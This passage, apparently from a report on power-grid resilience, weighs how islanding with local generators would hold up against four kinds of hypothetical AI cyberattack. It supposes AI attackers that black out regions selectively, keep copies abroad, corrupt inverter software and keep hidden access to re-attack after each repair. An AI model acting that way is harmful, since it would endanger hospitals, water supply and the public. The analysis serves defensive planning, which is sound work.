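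An AI attacker's need for power is a reason to expect selective attacks from some AI systems, but it gives little protection against the rest. An AI that runs in the country it attacks, and plans to keep running, has a reason to avoid a total blackout, because it needs electricity and people to replace failed parts and deliver fuel. But it might black out only the regions it does not use, or have copies in another country on a separate grid. A government that uses an AI as a weapon can run it on computers in its own country.

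### What islands would preserve in four kinds of attack

No AI has attacked a power grid, so any account of what islanding would protect in such an attack is inferred from human attacks and laboratory tests. How much it would protect depends mainly on what the attack leaves broken.

#### Brief switching

Suppose an AI opens the breakers at 2,000 substations without damaging anything. If 50 crews work in parallel and each substation takes an hour, they restore the last one after 40 hours, compared with six hours after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Some hospitals' diesel generators would run out of fuel in that time. An island with a larger supply could keep a hospital open through the second night.

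Islands would also add synchronization work. An AI that controlled their boundary switches could prevent a split or force one at a bad moment. A switch that acts on local measurements and ignores remote commands avoids most of that danger, but operators then can't use it to choose when to split.

#### Mass disabling of devices

The worst case for a grid of small generators is probably an AI that ruins the software in thousands of inverters and controllers. This would disable the equipment that islands depend on, while leaving the transformers and lines intact. The British plant and the Polish farms suggest that many small sites are poorly protected, and an AI could reach them even if they had no flaw in common.

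Repair would be slow. If 100 technicians each restored two controllers a day, restoring 10,000 would take 50 days. Large power plants also depend on controllers, but there are far fewer sites to visit, and they have engineers on site who can reload the programs, as staff did at the smaller Polish heating plant, whereas a solar farm with no staff has to wait for someone to drive there.

Islands are most likely to survive if they have a generator that a person can start and regulate by hand, such as a small hydroelectric plant or an older diesel engine. Solar farms that keep producing without outside contact, as the Polish ones did, would help if the attacker had reached only their communications. Homes with batteries could all lose backup power at once if the batteries depend on one manufacturer's online service. In this case, spreading generation across many sites mostly lengthens the recovery,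 unless the sites keep clean copies of their software and somebody nearby knows how to load them.

#### Physical destruction

To destroy a transformer, an AI on a computer would need people, weapons or robots under its control, or a way to make the equipment damage itself. The evidence that an attacker can do the latter is thin, since the apparent attempt near Kyiv in 2016 failed. Those attackers made coding errors that an AI might well have avoided, given how the models in Booz Allen's test recovered from dead ends, but working code alone would not have guaranteed damage.

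A government with missiles does not have this difficulty, and AI could make its strikes more effective. New generators in Ukraine were somewhat safer because they did not appear on old maps. Software that searched satellite images, permits and company records could probably find most of them. That would save the attacker the work of locating 1,800 small engines, but hitting them all would still take at least 1,800 weapons, so having many generators would still provide much of its protection.

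Islands would preserve the most after this kind of attack because replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. A local generator can supply water pumps, a hospital and boiler houses for those months, which no diesel tank can do. Ukraine's experience supports this, but it also shows the risk of relying on shared fuel. An attacker who had mapped the generators would presumably have mapped the gas compressors too.

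#### A sustained campaign

Human hackers get tired, change jobs and have other targets. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". An AI that kept hidden access to the system could wait for each repair and then attack again. If a controller works for two days after every repair and takes one day to fix, its island is down every third day and is of little use to a hospital.

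The owner can break this cycle by fixing the flaw each time, so that the next attack takes longer to prepare, or by disconnecting the island from outside networks and running it by hand, as Ukrainian companies ran their substations after the 2015 attack. Manual operation takes many workers, because keeping one person on duty around the clock requires about five, allowing for leave. Staffing 300 substations would therefore take 1,500 people, while staffing only the 20 that supply critical loads would take 100. Dividing the grid in advance would let a utility choose those 20 and leave the other 280 to crews who visit when they can.

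An attacker would still have some ways to disrupt disconnected islands. Technicians' laptops and new parts can carry malicious software in. An attack on a fuel supplier's ordering system could also stop deliveries to an island that runs on diesel.
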